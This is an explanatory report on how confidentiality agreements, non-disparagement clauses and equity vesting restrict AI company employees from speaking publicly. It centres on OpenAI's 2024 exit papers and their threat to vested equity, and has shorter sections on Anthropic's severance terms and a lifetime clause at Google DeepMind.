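# Non-disparagement agreements and equity as limits on AI safety staff speaking publicly

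## What AI company staff sign and what they own

People who work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sign contracts that limit what they may say about their employer. One such limit is a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise a company, even truthfully and without revealing any secret. Many employees also receive a large part of their pay as equity, meaning shares in the company or rights that can later become shares. Equity can discourage criticism even without such a promise, because an employee who speaks out may lose shares or the chance to sell them. The subject drew wide attention in May 2024, when the press revealed that OpenAI was telling departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause or lose equity they had already earned.

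What these employees say matters because their employers hold most of the evidence about how risky the systems are. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, said that AI companies know a good deal about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how serious the risks are. It added that the companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Two years later, Nolan (2026) found in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The signatories were campaigning, so a reader may discount their account a little, but its core is hard to dispute. When an unreleased model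 misbehaves in a company's tests, outsiders learn of it only if the company, an evaluator it has invited in or a member of its staff tells them.

### The confidentiality agreement

The documents are easiest to understand in the order an employee receives them. The example here is a hypothetical safety researcher who joins a private AI company and resigns after two and a half years.

When an employee joins, she signs a confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which she promises not to reveal non-public information, whether or not it is critical of the company. OpenAI's version is called the Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) drew up for a departing employee restate this duty. Their list of "proprietary information" includes trade secrets, computer programs and data, as well as policies, staffing, practices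 and "philosophies". The employee must keep all of it in confidence "at all times", including after she leaves, and needs the written consent of OpenAI's chief operating officer to reveal any of it.

A list like that mixes trade secrets with other confidential information, which Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, distinguishes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He counts as trade secrets only those facts about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it and make the company lose its lead. Confidential information is anything non-public. His example is a company that openly discusses internally how little it cares whether its AI systems make fair decisions. An employee could not repeat that outside, although it would teach a competitor nothing. Safety test results will often also be embarrassing to the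 company and of little use to a rival. But a detailed account of why a test failed may reveal how the model works, and Saunders accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some things private.

### The equity grant

The job comes with a grant of equity, which the researcher earns over time by staying at the company. This process is called vesting. Vested equity is the shares or similar units she has already earned, and unvested equity is the part of the grant she loses if she leaves before a set date.

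Say the company grants her 4,800 units, which vest over four years at 100 a month, with a one-year minimum. Nothing vests for the first eleven months. At the end of the twelfth, 1,200 units vest at once, and another 100 vest each month after that. When she leaves after 30 months, she keeps her 3,000 vested units and loses the other 1,800. At $1,000 a unit, she keeps $3 million and loses $1.8 million. Each further month of work would have added $100,000 to what she kept.

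Real grants can be similar to this one but larger. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, in his case $1.30. A quarter of the options vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. At the end of 2025, he could use about 5.8 million and was still waiting for about 8.2 million.

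The one-year minimum has changed more than any other part of the pattern. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the old arrangement as a year's wait for the first 25% of the package to vest. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), OpenAI shortened that wait from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar change in between. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the purpose was to let new employees take risks without fear of dismissal before their first equity vested. OpenAI presumably had technical risks in mind, but the change also matters to a new employee who is deciding whether to make a complaint, because under a one-year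 minimum she would lose the whole grant if she were dismissed in the eleventh month.

The loss of equity under a contract term is called forfeiture. When the researcher resigns, her 1,800 unvested units go back to the company, as is usual. OpenAI's exit papers likewise end vesting on the last day of employment. If the company also took her 3,000 vested units, the forfeiture would be a clawback, and she would lose pay for work she had already done. Both vested and unvested equity can be worth billions of dollars across a whole workforce. Anthropic's outstanding options had a paper value of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting what the holders would have to pay for the shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. About $50.1 billion of that had vested, and about $48 billion had not.

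### Why vested equity may not be money

The researcher also cannot yet turn her $3 million into cash. Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, and the company often has a say in whether a holder may sell. She has to wait until the company lists on a stock market, another firm buys it, or it holds a tender offer, which is an organised sale in which staff may sell shares to investors.

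Staff at a private AI company can sell their shares when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's shares had no public market before its stock-market listing in November 2026, according to its pre-listing filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In February of that year, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was working on a deal to let some employees sell part of their equity. Outside investors would buy the shares, and only current and former employees with at least a year's service could take part, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. The sale closed in April at about $25.91 a share, for a total of about $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK.

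A former employee who hopes to sell her equity in the next sale therefore depends on a company she may want to criticise. Saunders raised this worry about OpenAI, which he thought had not made clear whether it would bar critics from ever selling their equity.

A stock-market listing reduces the dependence gradually. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, with a lock-up, a period after a listing in which existing holders may not sell freely. Most holders had to wait up to 180 days, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). IBTimes UK adds that eligible holders could sell a further 35% after the company released its annual results for 2026, though terms varied between holders. If the researcher's company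 listed on those terms, she could sell 300 of her 3,000 units on the first day, 1,050 after the annual results, and the remaining 1,650 when the lock-up ended.

Google and Meta have long been public companies, so their staff can sell vested shares on the stock market. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June 2026. OpenAI is the major exception. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. OpenAI employees still rely on sales the company allows.

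### The separation agreement

When a researcher resigns, the company may offer her a separation agreement, a contract that usually gives a departing employee money in exchange for promises. The money is normally severance, which she had not already earned, so she can turn it down and be no worse off than on the day she gave notice. But if the company instead offers her the equity she thought was already hers, refusing would leave her worse off.

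The most common promise in return is a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the employer. The release that OpenAI used in 2024 covers claims "known or unknown", including those for wrongful termination, discrimination, whistleblowing and retaliation (dismissal or other harm done to someone because they raised a concern). It excludes only claims that the law does not let a person waive. A release weakens the employee's position if the company has already punished her for raising concerns internally, but it does not restrict what she may tell a newspaper.

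The general release that OpenAI gave departing employees also contained a non-disparagement clause and a duty to keep the release itself confidential, according to an explanation by the journalist Kelsey Piper, reproduced in the forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. Piper explains that even an employee who had studied OpenAI's equity contract closely could have assumed the release would only waive legal claims, as readers of a contract tend to do.

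Under that clause, the departing employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A company can already sue for defamation over false statements that damage it, so the employee mostly gives up the freedom to say true things and offer opinions. The clause was not mutual, because OpenAI did not promise to avoid disparaging the employee.

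### Criticism, disclosure and who is listening

Journalists often call all of these documents NDAs, which hides the most important difference between them. Suppose the researcher, after leaving and signing everything, tells a reporter, "The company is reckless." She has shared an opinion but no internal facts, so she has breached only the non-disparagement clause, not the confidentiality agreement.

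Now suppose she says, "The test on this date failed." That breaches the confidentiality agreement because it reveals a non-public fact. Saying that the test passed would also breach it. News of the failed test may well breach the non-disparagement clause too, since it harms the company's reputation, but the company could object under the confidentiality agreement alone.

If an employee tells a reporter that her company is reckless, the reporter will ask how she knows, and she usually can't answer truthfully without disclosing confidential information. The distinction between criticism and disclosure also shapes how each side describes a dismissal. OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers in September 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported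 this explanation and that the three researchers dispute it.

Whether the researcher breaches either promise also depends on whom she tells. If she says either sentence to her managers or the board while she still works there, she ordinarily breaches neither promise, because she has told no outsider. But these are the people whose decisions she doubts. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* objects that confidentiality agreements left its signatories free to voice concerns only to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". As an example of how an internal channel can fail, Saunders describes a whistleblower phone line that leads to a single board member, who can tell which employee is calling and can keep the matter quiet if it would embarrass the company.

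A regulator is an outsider, so an employee needs an exception to report to one. The contract may include such an exception, called a carve-out. OpenAI's 2024 release had one, under which the employee remained free to give information to a state or federal agency. Where the contract has no carve-out, the law can protect the employee's report from punishment and override contrary contract terms. A report protected in this way is called a protected disclosure. Such laws mostly concern illegal conduct, however, and a company can take a serious risk with an AI system without breaking the law. Saunders adds that there may be no regulator with the expertise to judge the concern. He and the other signatories therefore also wanted an independent organisation that could receive confidential concerns and warn in general terms that something was wrong.

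There is usually no exception for speaking to the public. An exception for agencies does not cover an interview or a social media post, so if the researcher has signed both promises, both of her sentences would be breaches there. She may also be unsure what counts as a disclosure, such as whether she can say that she resigned over safety. Even if lawyers told her that a court would never enforce the clause against her, she might still decide to say nothing. Silence caused by fear of a rule or penalty, even one that would not be enforced, is called a chilling effect.

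These papers can restrain an employee in four ways, and several can apply to the same person. First, the company can forbid criticism and threaten equity she has already earned, so the researcher could lose her $3 million over one newspaper interview. Second, it can forbid criticism but leave her vested equity alone, typically in return for severance. If she breaks that agreement, the company can sue her and perhaps demand the severance back. Third, even if the company doesn't forbid criticism, she may keep quiet before she leaves because she would lose her unvested units if dismissed, and afterwards because she wants the other 3,000 to sell at a good price. Fourth, the company can hold her to the confidentiality agreement from her first day, under which she may call the company reckless but may not say which test failed.

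## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and threatened to cancel equity they had already earned if they refused. The terms were spread across three documents that employees saw at different times. Their equity grants bound them to the rules of a holding company called Aestas. When they resigned, OpenAI told them in an offboarding letter to sign a release of legal claims, which contained the non-disparagement clause, or lose their vested units.

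On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that former OpenAI staff were under a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Five days later, she published the key documents in the Vox article *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*.

### The rules for staff equity

At the time, OpenAI's staff held units in Aestas Management Company rather than ordinary shares. These units entitled them to part of any future profits. Aestas Management Company held matching units in a second company, Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April, applied to staff as though they held their units in Aestas, LLC directly. Its first page carried a warning that Aestas, LLC might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash without any obligation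 to the holders.

Most of the rules for people who left were ordinary. Sections 7.5(a) and 7.5(b) set the usual four-year vesting schedule and cancelled unvested units.

Under an unusual provision, Section 7.5(c), a departing employee had 60 days to sign and deliver a general release of claims. If she missed the deadline, she lost all her units as of the day she left and had to return any payments she had received on them since. The hypothetical researcher would have lost not only her unvested units but also her 3,000 vested ones, worth $3 million, which she had already worked long enough to earn.

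OpenAI also controlled what the departing employee would sign, because the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". The section set only three limits on this power and did not mention criticism. OpenAI could not use the release to remove her right to have the company cover certain legal liabilities, her claim to payments it had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or her claims over anything that happened after she left.

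### The letter and the release

In the offboarding letter, OpenAI confirmed the employee's last day and declared her a "Withdrawn Member" of Aestas from that date, which started the 60-day period. It cited section 4 of her unit grant agreements, the contracts that granted her equity, and told her that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units. OpenAI did not mention the promise not to criticise the company in this letter either.

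Under clause 1(a) of OpenAI's general release, a departing employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". OpenAI offered no severance or new equity. In return for keeping her vested equity, the employee gave up her legal claims and agreed in clause 14 not to disparage the company or its officers, directors, investors or lawyers. This promise had no end date. She also promised not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors.

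Clause 10 made the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". The employee could discuss them with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but if one of them told anybody else, the employee would be liable for the breach. The clause made exceptions for legal orders, certain labour rights and information about sexual harassment. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The wording of clause 10 is a little narrower. It covers the "terms and monetary settlement amount", so a former employee might have been free to say that she had signed an agreement, though few people would have wanted to test this with millions of dollars at risk.

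The secrecy made the ban on criticism more effective. A former employee who said nothing about OpenAI could not explain her silence, so outsiders could not tell whether she had no criticism or was barred from voicing it. The secrecy also kept former employees, who were best placed to warn current staff about the exit papers, from doing so.

An employee who refused to sign risked losing her equity within 60 days. Signing did not end the threat, because she could still lose the equity if she criticised the company at any time afterwards. If OpenAI established that she had breached the agreement, clause 11 allowed it to recover its legal fees and whatever she had received under the agreement, including the equity. If the researcher had signed, kept her 3,000 units and criticised the company on a podcast five years later, OpenAI could have brought a claim for the units, which clause 20 would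 have sent to private arbitration in San Francisco.

Clause 5 contained the carve-out for government agencies, but in it she also gave up any money an agency might recover from OpenAI on her behalf. Whistleblowers later reported OpenAI's agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Other powers over a former employee's units

The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI further ways to act against someone who had left. Section 7.5(d) allowed it to cancel a holder's units, including vested ones, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the Company", but only if it had removed the holder on one of three grounds in section 7.3(b). Two of these were technical, covering improper admission to Aestas and holdings split among too many owners. The important one was ground (2), which applied if OpenAI decided in good faith that keeping the holder as a full member would be "materially adverse" to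 its interests, or if it had "Cause" to remove her. Vox described the cancellation power more broadly than the text does, as covering any employee whom the company dismissed.

The end of employment and the disclosure of confidential information were separate grounds for removal, and neither triggered cancellation under section 7.5(d). But ground (2) was broad enough that OpenAI might have tried to use it against a critic. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have used it against someone who had already resigned, because the offboarding letter had already made her a withdrawn member and it is hard to see how she could be removed again.

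Once she had withdrawn, the agreement treated her as an "Assignee", a holder who could receive money from her units but had no vote and no right to see the company's books. Section 7.8(g) allowed OpenAI to buy out an assignee at any time, even if she did not want to sell, for cash equal to the units' fair market value. A buyout would therefore have deprived her only of any later growth in their value.

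Section 7.9(a) covered tender offers. The manager of Aestas, another OpenAI company, decided when a sale took place, how many units people could sell and at what price, and which holders could take part. The section listed no criteria for excluding someone.

For a former employee, being excluded from tender offers could matter almost as much as having her units cancelled. Under section 7.2(a), she could not transfer her units to anyone without OpenAI's consent, even in a private sale. The company had no duty to distribute profits, and it alone decided whether to buy her out. Tender offers were therefore the only realistic way to get money for the units while OpenAI remained private. If OpenAI barred the researcher from every sale, she would still own units worth $3 million on paper, but she could not use that money to buy a house or to live on while she looked for other work.

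Exclusion was still less severe than cancellation, because the units continued to exist and OpenAI might reverse its decision. It was also easier to use, because OpenAI did not have to prove a breach or cancel anything, and could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox made this last point about the company's public assurances.

### How OpenAI pressed people to sign

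Emails that Piper obtained show how OpenAI used its powers under these documents on particular people. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks and was warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". The representative added that this was true for everyone and that "we're just doing things by the book".

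The seven-day deadline came from clause 24 of the release, under which the offer lapsed if the employee did not sign in time. But the Aestas agreement allowed 60 days to deliver a release. Section 7.5(c) did not cancel her units on the eighth day, so in principle she could still have delivered one during the remaining 53 days. However, only a release acceptable to OpenAI would count, and she could not be sure the company would offer her another. An employee without a lawyer was unlikely to work this out within a week.

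One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers with a different threat: if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other chances to sell that the company arranged. OpenAI was now using its power under section 7.9(a) to obtain a signature. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

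The evidence for the cancellation threat is strong, because the threat appeared in standard paperwork and in emails to more than one person. Vox cited only one former employee's papers for the tender-offer threat, so it is uncertain how often OpenAI made it. Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law whether the company's conduct was normal. One, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

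### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Most former employees signed the exit agreement, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left by 18 April 2024, refused. He had written that he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (AI systems generally smarter than humans). He said the equity he gave up by refusing was about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from his time there and could not reveal the company's secrets.

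Piper reported that he had to surrender what would probably have become a huge sum. After her article appeared, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. The two accounts are compatible. Section 7.5(c) gave him 60 days, and if he left in April, that period had not ended when the article was published on 17 May. He had decided on the basis of papers under which he would lose everything, and OpenAI then said it would not carry out the threat. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this as a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

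Kokotajlo's case shows how much the threat could cost someone who believed it, even if OpenAI never cancelled any units. It also shows that the threat did not work on everybody. But his decision is weak evidence of how others would have decided, since few people will give up most of their family's wealth to keep a right they may never use.

### What the executives knew

On 18 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In an internal message that later leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019. He said his team had noticed it about a month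 earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

The signatures on the documents make these accounts harder to accept. Altman signed the Aestas agreement three times, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members, including the existing ones. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president responsible for staff, signed the offboarding letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release that offered people nothing except their own vested units. Vox asked OpenAI how the cancellation clauses could have entered the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but did not answer directly.

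Altman's signatures prove that he approved an agreement containing the power to cancel vested units 13 months before he said he had not known about it. He may not have read section 7.5(c), which is one dense paragraph in a contract of more than 50 pages, and chief executives often sign long agreements that their lawyers have prepared. Even if he had read it carefully, he would not have learned from it that OpenAI was making staff choose between their equity and their freedom to speak, because the section contains no ban on criticism.

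Kwon's position is more awkward because the offboarding letter is short and the demand to sign within 60 days is in a plain sentence of its own. He may have meant that nobody had recognised the term as a problem until April 2024, which is possible if the company had copied the same paperwork since 2019. But that does not explain why representatives were pressing people to sign that spring, or why the revised papers included the tender-offer threat. Somebody at OpenAI understood that equity could be used to get signatures, though the documents do not show who.

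Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). At least one former researcher, Todor Markov, remained unconvinced. In a court declaration in April 2025, he stated that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew and how involved he was. Fortune (2025) reported the declaration, which accompanied a brief from former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his statement is an accusation rather than a finding by the court. Based on the published documents alone, OpenAI's leaders were responsible for the terms and had every opportunity to know them, but it is not clear from them what Altman actually knew.

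### Whether the agreement was enforceable

If vested equity belonged to the employee in any case, as Altman wrote, it is hard to see what OpenAI gave her for her silence. A contract normally binds people only if each side gives the other something, which lawyers call consideration. A promise to do what one already has to do does not ordinarily count. For example, an employer usually cannot buy a new promise from a worker by paying her the salary it already owes her for last month.

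Clause 1(a) of the general release let the employee keep her vested units, and clause 2 described this as the entire monetary consideration. The argument is that she had already earned those units by working, so OpenAI gave her nothing new in return for her promise not to criticise it, and the promise was not binding.

OpenAI's best reply would have been that the employee never fully owned her units. The Aestas agreement made them conditional on a release, and according to the offboarding letter, section 4 of each grant did too. By signing, she kept something she would otherwise have lost. If Kwon was right that the provision dated from 2019, most staff had received their equity on that condition.

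This reply is weak because the condition was a release of claims. A release ends disputes about the past, while a non-disparagement clause restricts what someone may say for the rest of her life. OpenAI could have pointed to the phrase "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", but the power to approve the wording of a release probably does not include the power to add any promise the company likes. If it did, OpenAI could also have demanded that departing employees never work in AI again. An employee could therefore accept that she had to sign a release but deny that she had to promise not to criticize the company.

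OpenAI might also have found consideration elsewhere in the document. Courts do not usually ask whether a bargain was fair, and a small benefit can be enough. Under clause 20, both sides agreed to take disputes to arbitration and gave up their right to a judge or jury, so OpenAI promised something too. The release was also described as a settlement, and settling a genuine dispute can count as consideration even if one side would have lost. But an employee who resigned on good terms had no dispute to settle, and the arbitration promise gave them little in return for a lifelong restriction.

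The lack of consideration was a serious argument against the non-disparagement clause but a weaker one against the release of claims, because staff had already agreed to the release as a condition of their equity. Under clause 18, an arbitrator could have struck out the non-disparagement clause as invalid and kept the release. An employee could also have argued that having seven days to sign, under a threat to her vested equity, amounted to improper pressure, though in clause 9 she declared that she was signing voluntarily and without duress. No public ruling has settled these questions.

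The researcher would have risked a large loss even with a good legal argument. If her lawyer had put her chance of winning at 80%, she would still have had a 20% chance of losing $3 million, an expected loss of $600,000. The losing side would normally have had to pay the winner's legal fees as well.

### The memo of 23 May 2024

Altman's apology did not release anyone from an agreement they had already signed. In *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that the only remedy so far was an offer to let former employees contact Altman privately. Each of them therefore had to ask the chief executive for permission to criticise him.

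On 23 May, OpenAI sent a memo to former employees and shared it with current ones. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed the release. It also said it would not enforce any non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms (promises not to recruit a company's staff or take its customers) that the person had signed. One recipient, Andrew Carr, posted the full text on X, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024).

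OpenAI said publicly that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Usually, only people who had negotiated their own exit terms would have a mutual clause, so the exception did not affect those who had signed the standard release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees.

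OpenAI had no legal need for the exception, because a company can give up its own right to enforce a promise without asking the other side. It may have thought it unfair to let a former employee attack it while it could not respond, and some people with mutual clauses may have valued the company's silence about them. But the people who could negotiate special terms were probably more senior, and they may have known the most about how OpenAI handled risk. In its statement, OpenAI neither named them nor said how many there were. If their agreements also had a secrecy clause, they could not easily say that they were still bound, though several of their former colleagues later said publicly that they were free.

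The memo left other restrictions in place. Confidentiality agreements still applied to everyone, and neither CNBC nor Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had restored the legal claims people had waived, such as claims for retaliation. OpenAI promised not to cancel units, but sections 7.5(c) and 7.5(d) remained in the Aestas agreement. A former employee could have cited the memo in a dispute, and OpenAI would have found it very hard to go back on a written promise to her. But the memo, as reported, contained no promise that critics could take part in tender offers. Vox had written the day before that OpenAI still needed to make that commitment.

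### Who could sell afterwards

Former staff had good reason to worry about tender offers, because OpenAI had already treated them differently from current staff. CNBC (2024) reported on 11 June that the company had held three rounds, in mid-2021, in the spring of 2023 and between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. Palazzolo and Victor reported in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees* that former staff took part in the latest round, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but they needed an invitation.

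OpenAI changed its policy later that month. Current and former employees would take part equally in annual tender offers, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The company also said it would not enforce any provision that forced holders to sell at fair market value, which addressed the power in section 7.8(g), and that it would revise its documents to match. CNBC also reported that OpenAI would no longer exclude former employees who worked for competitors from official tender offers. This change is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI spokesperson's statement to Vox in May that former employees had been eligible to sell regardless of where they worked.

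The one remaining difference was that current employees had priority if holders wanted to sell more equity than the buyers would take. This rule disadvantaged everyone who had left, whether or not they had criticised the company, so it was much less of a threat than a power to single out individuals.

In the next big sale, in December 2024, the Japanese investment group SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Participants had to have held their units for more than two years and could each sell up to $10 million, and current employees still had priority, according to Fortune (2024). Former employees who might have been able to sell included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who were by then running Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Under the earlier rules, working for a competitor had counted against a seller.

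Later share sales also included former employees. Fortune (2025) reported that current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares in August 2025. OpenAI replaced its old profit units with ordinary equity after restructuring in October 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). In August 2026, current and former employees sold about $7 billion more at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

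That valuation was about ten times the one at which staff had sold in early 2024, although the gain on each unit was smaller because OpenAI had issued new shares in between. If OpenAI had barred a former employee from the 2024 sale but let her into the 2026 one, she would have lost time and security but kept the growth. If it had cancelled her units, she would have had nothing to sell, and if it had forced her to sell in 2024, she would have missed the whole increase. In 2026 OpenAI, rather than an outside investor, bought the shares, so a former employee who wanted to sell needed the company both to organise the sale and to pay her.

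## Non-disparagement clauses at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all had staff promise not to criticise them, but there is no evidence that any of the three threatened equity an employee had already earned. How much the promise restricts an employee depends on when she signed it, what she got in return, how long it lasts, whether she may reveal that it exists, and whether the company enforces it.

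### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to say anything bad about the company and never to reveal that promise. He cited private information. OpenAI had released most of its former staff from similar promises a few weeks earlier. Habryka knew of no threat to vested equity at Anthropic, but he thought the effect on public debate was about as bad as at OpenAI.

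Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's cofounders, replied on the forum that the company had never tied a non-disparagement clause to vested equity, but had put such clauses in its severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had since concluded that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce it against anyone who raised concerns about safety at Anthropic.

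McCandlish also regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention their non-disparagement clauses. Habryka objected that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade signers to mention the clause. A former employee who had signed one confirmed this, but thought McCandlish might not have known. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that anyone who had signed one could now say so, whatever it required. Habryka pressed him to admit plainly that the secret agreements existed, and the former employee's account leaves little doubt that they did.

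Others on the forum criticised Anthropic for its timing. Anthropic began changing its contracts two weeks after OpenAI's exit papers became public, but it acknowledged the old terms only after Habryka wrote about them. Rewriting standard contracts takes time, but Anthropic could have told former employees in a single email that they could speak.

McCandlish's promise not to enforce the clause was also narrower than OpenAI's, because it covered only concerns about safety. It would have protected a researcher who left Anthropic with severance and later said publicly that its tests for dangerous capabilities were too weak. It might not have protected her if she had criticised a military contract or the company's lobbying, since people disagree about whether these are safety concerns. One forum member asked McCandlish whether Anthropic would still enforce the clause on other subjects. The former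 employee who had described the secret agreement later reported that Anthropic had released them from all of it, including on subjects other than safety, but that its position on everyone else remained unclear.

Anthropic was more generous than OpenAI about mutual clauses, which OpenAI had kept in force. McCandlish said Anthropic would keep honouring its side of these agreements. He also said people could reveal their agreements and raise safety concerns, and he made no exception for mutual ones.

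The main defence of Anthropic's terms is that an employee could turn them down. A startup founder made this argument on the forum, noting that severance is usually only a few weeks' or months' pay. If the researcher earns $300,000 a year and the company offers her three months' pay for promising not to disparage it, she loses $75,000 by refusing but keeps her 3,000 vested units, worth $3 million. Under OpenAI's papers, refusing would have put the $3 million at risk, 40 times the severance.

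The founder added that the terms were common. Two severance templates the founder had received, one from a leading investor and one from a law firm, contained both a ban on criticism and a duty to keep the agreement confidential. Companies have ordinary reasons for wanting both. A dismissed employee may not know all the reasons for her dismissal, and her employer often cannot give its side without revealing details about her colleagues or inviting a lawsuit. Keeping the terms confidential stops the next person from demanding the same payment. Anthropic therefore probably took its clauses from a lawyer's template rather than designing them to hide risks from the public. But a company can keep the size of a payment secret without hiding the ban on criticism, so these reasons do not justify the secrecy that Habryka objected to.

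The employee's freedom to refuse also does not help the public, which is not a party to the agreement and loses whatever the employee would have said. Companies tend to offer severance more often to people they dismiss or lay off than to those who resign. Those dismissed would include anyone who lost their job after a dispute over safety, who may have the most to say and, without a salary, need the money most.

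Even so, Habryka probably overstated how closely Anthropic's terms resembled OpenAI's. OpenAI's exit papers pressured any departing employee with vested units, whereas Anthropic's terms affected only people it offered severance. At least one employee who left in mid-2023 reported not being offered any. McCandlish did not say how many people had signed.

McCandlish also pointed to an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A forum member explained that the line ran on an outside platform, which people could still use after leaving the company. By default, reports went to McCandlish, the officer in charge of the policy. Employees who did not trust him could instead report to the board, where Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive, was responsible for handling reports. Forum members asked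 for a director less close to the chief executive. The line may help get a breach corrected, but it does not cover a former employee's concern that the policy itself is too weak.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, included a ban on criticism in papers that some of its British staff signed when they joined. The ban applied during their employment and indefinitely after they left.

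Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who had both resigned over Google's military work, made the clause public on 21 October 2026. Liguori, a research engineer, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. Kirsch, a senior research scientist, posted the text of the clause on X. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that it came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and contained no exception for protected disclosures. He said he had raised the problem with Google in a formal protected disclosure in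 September, and that nothing had changed.

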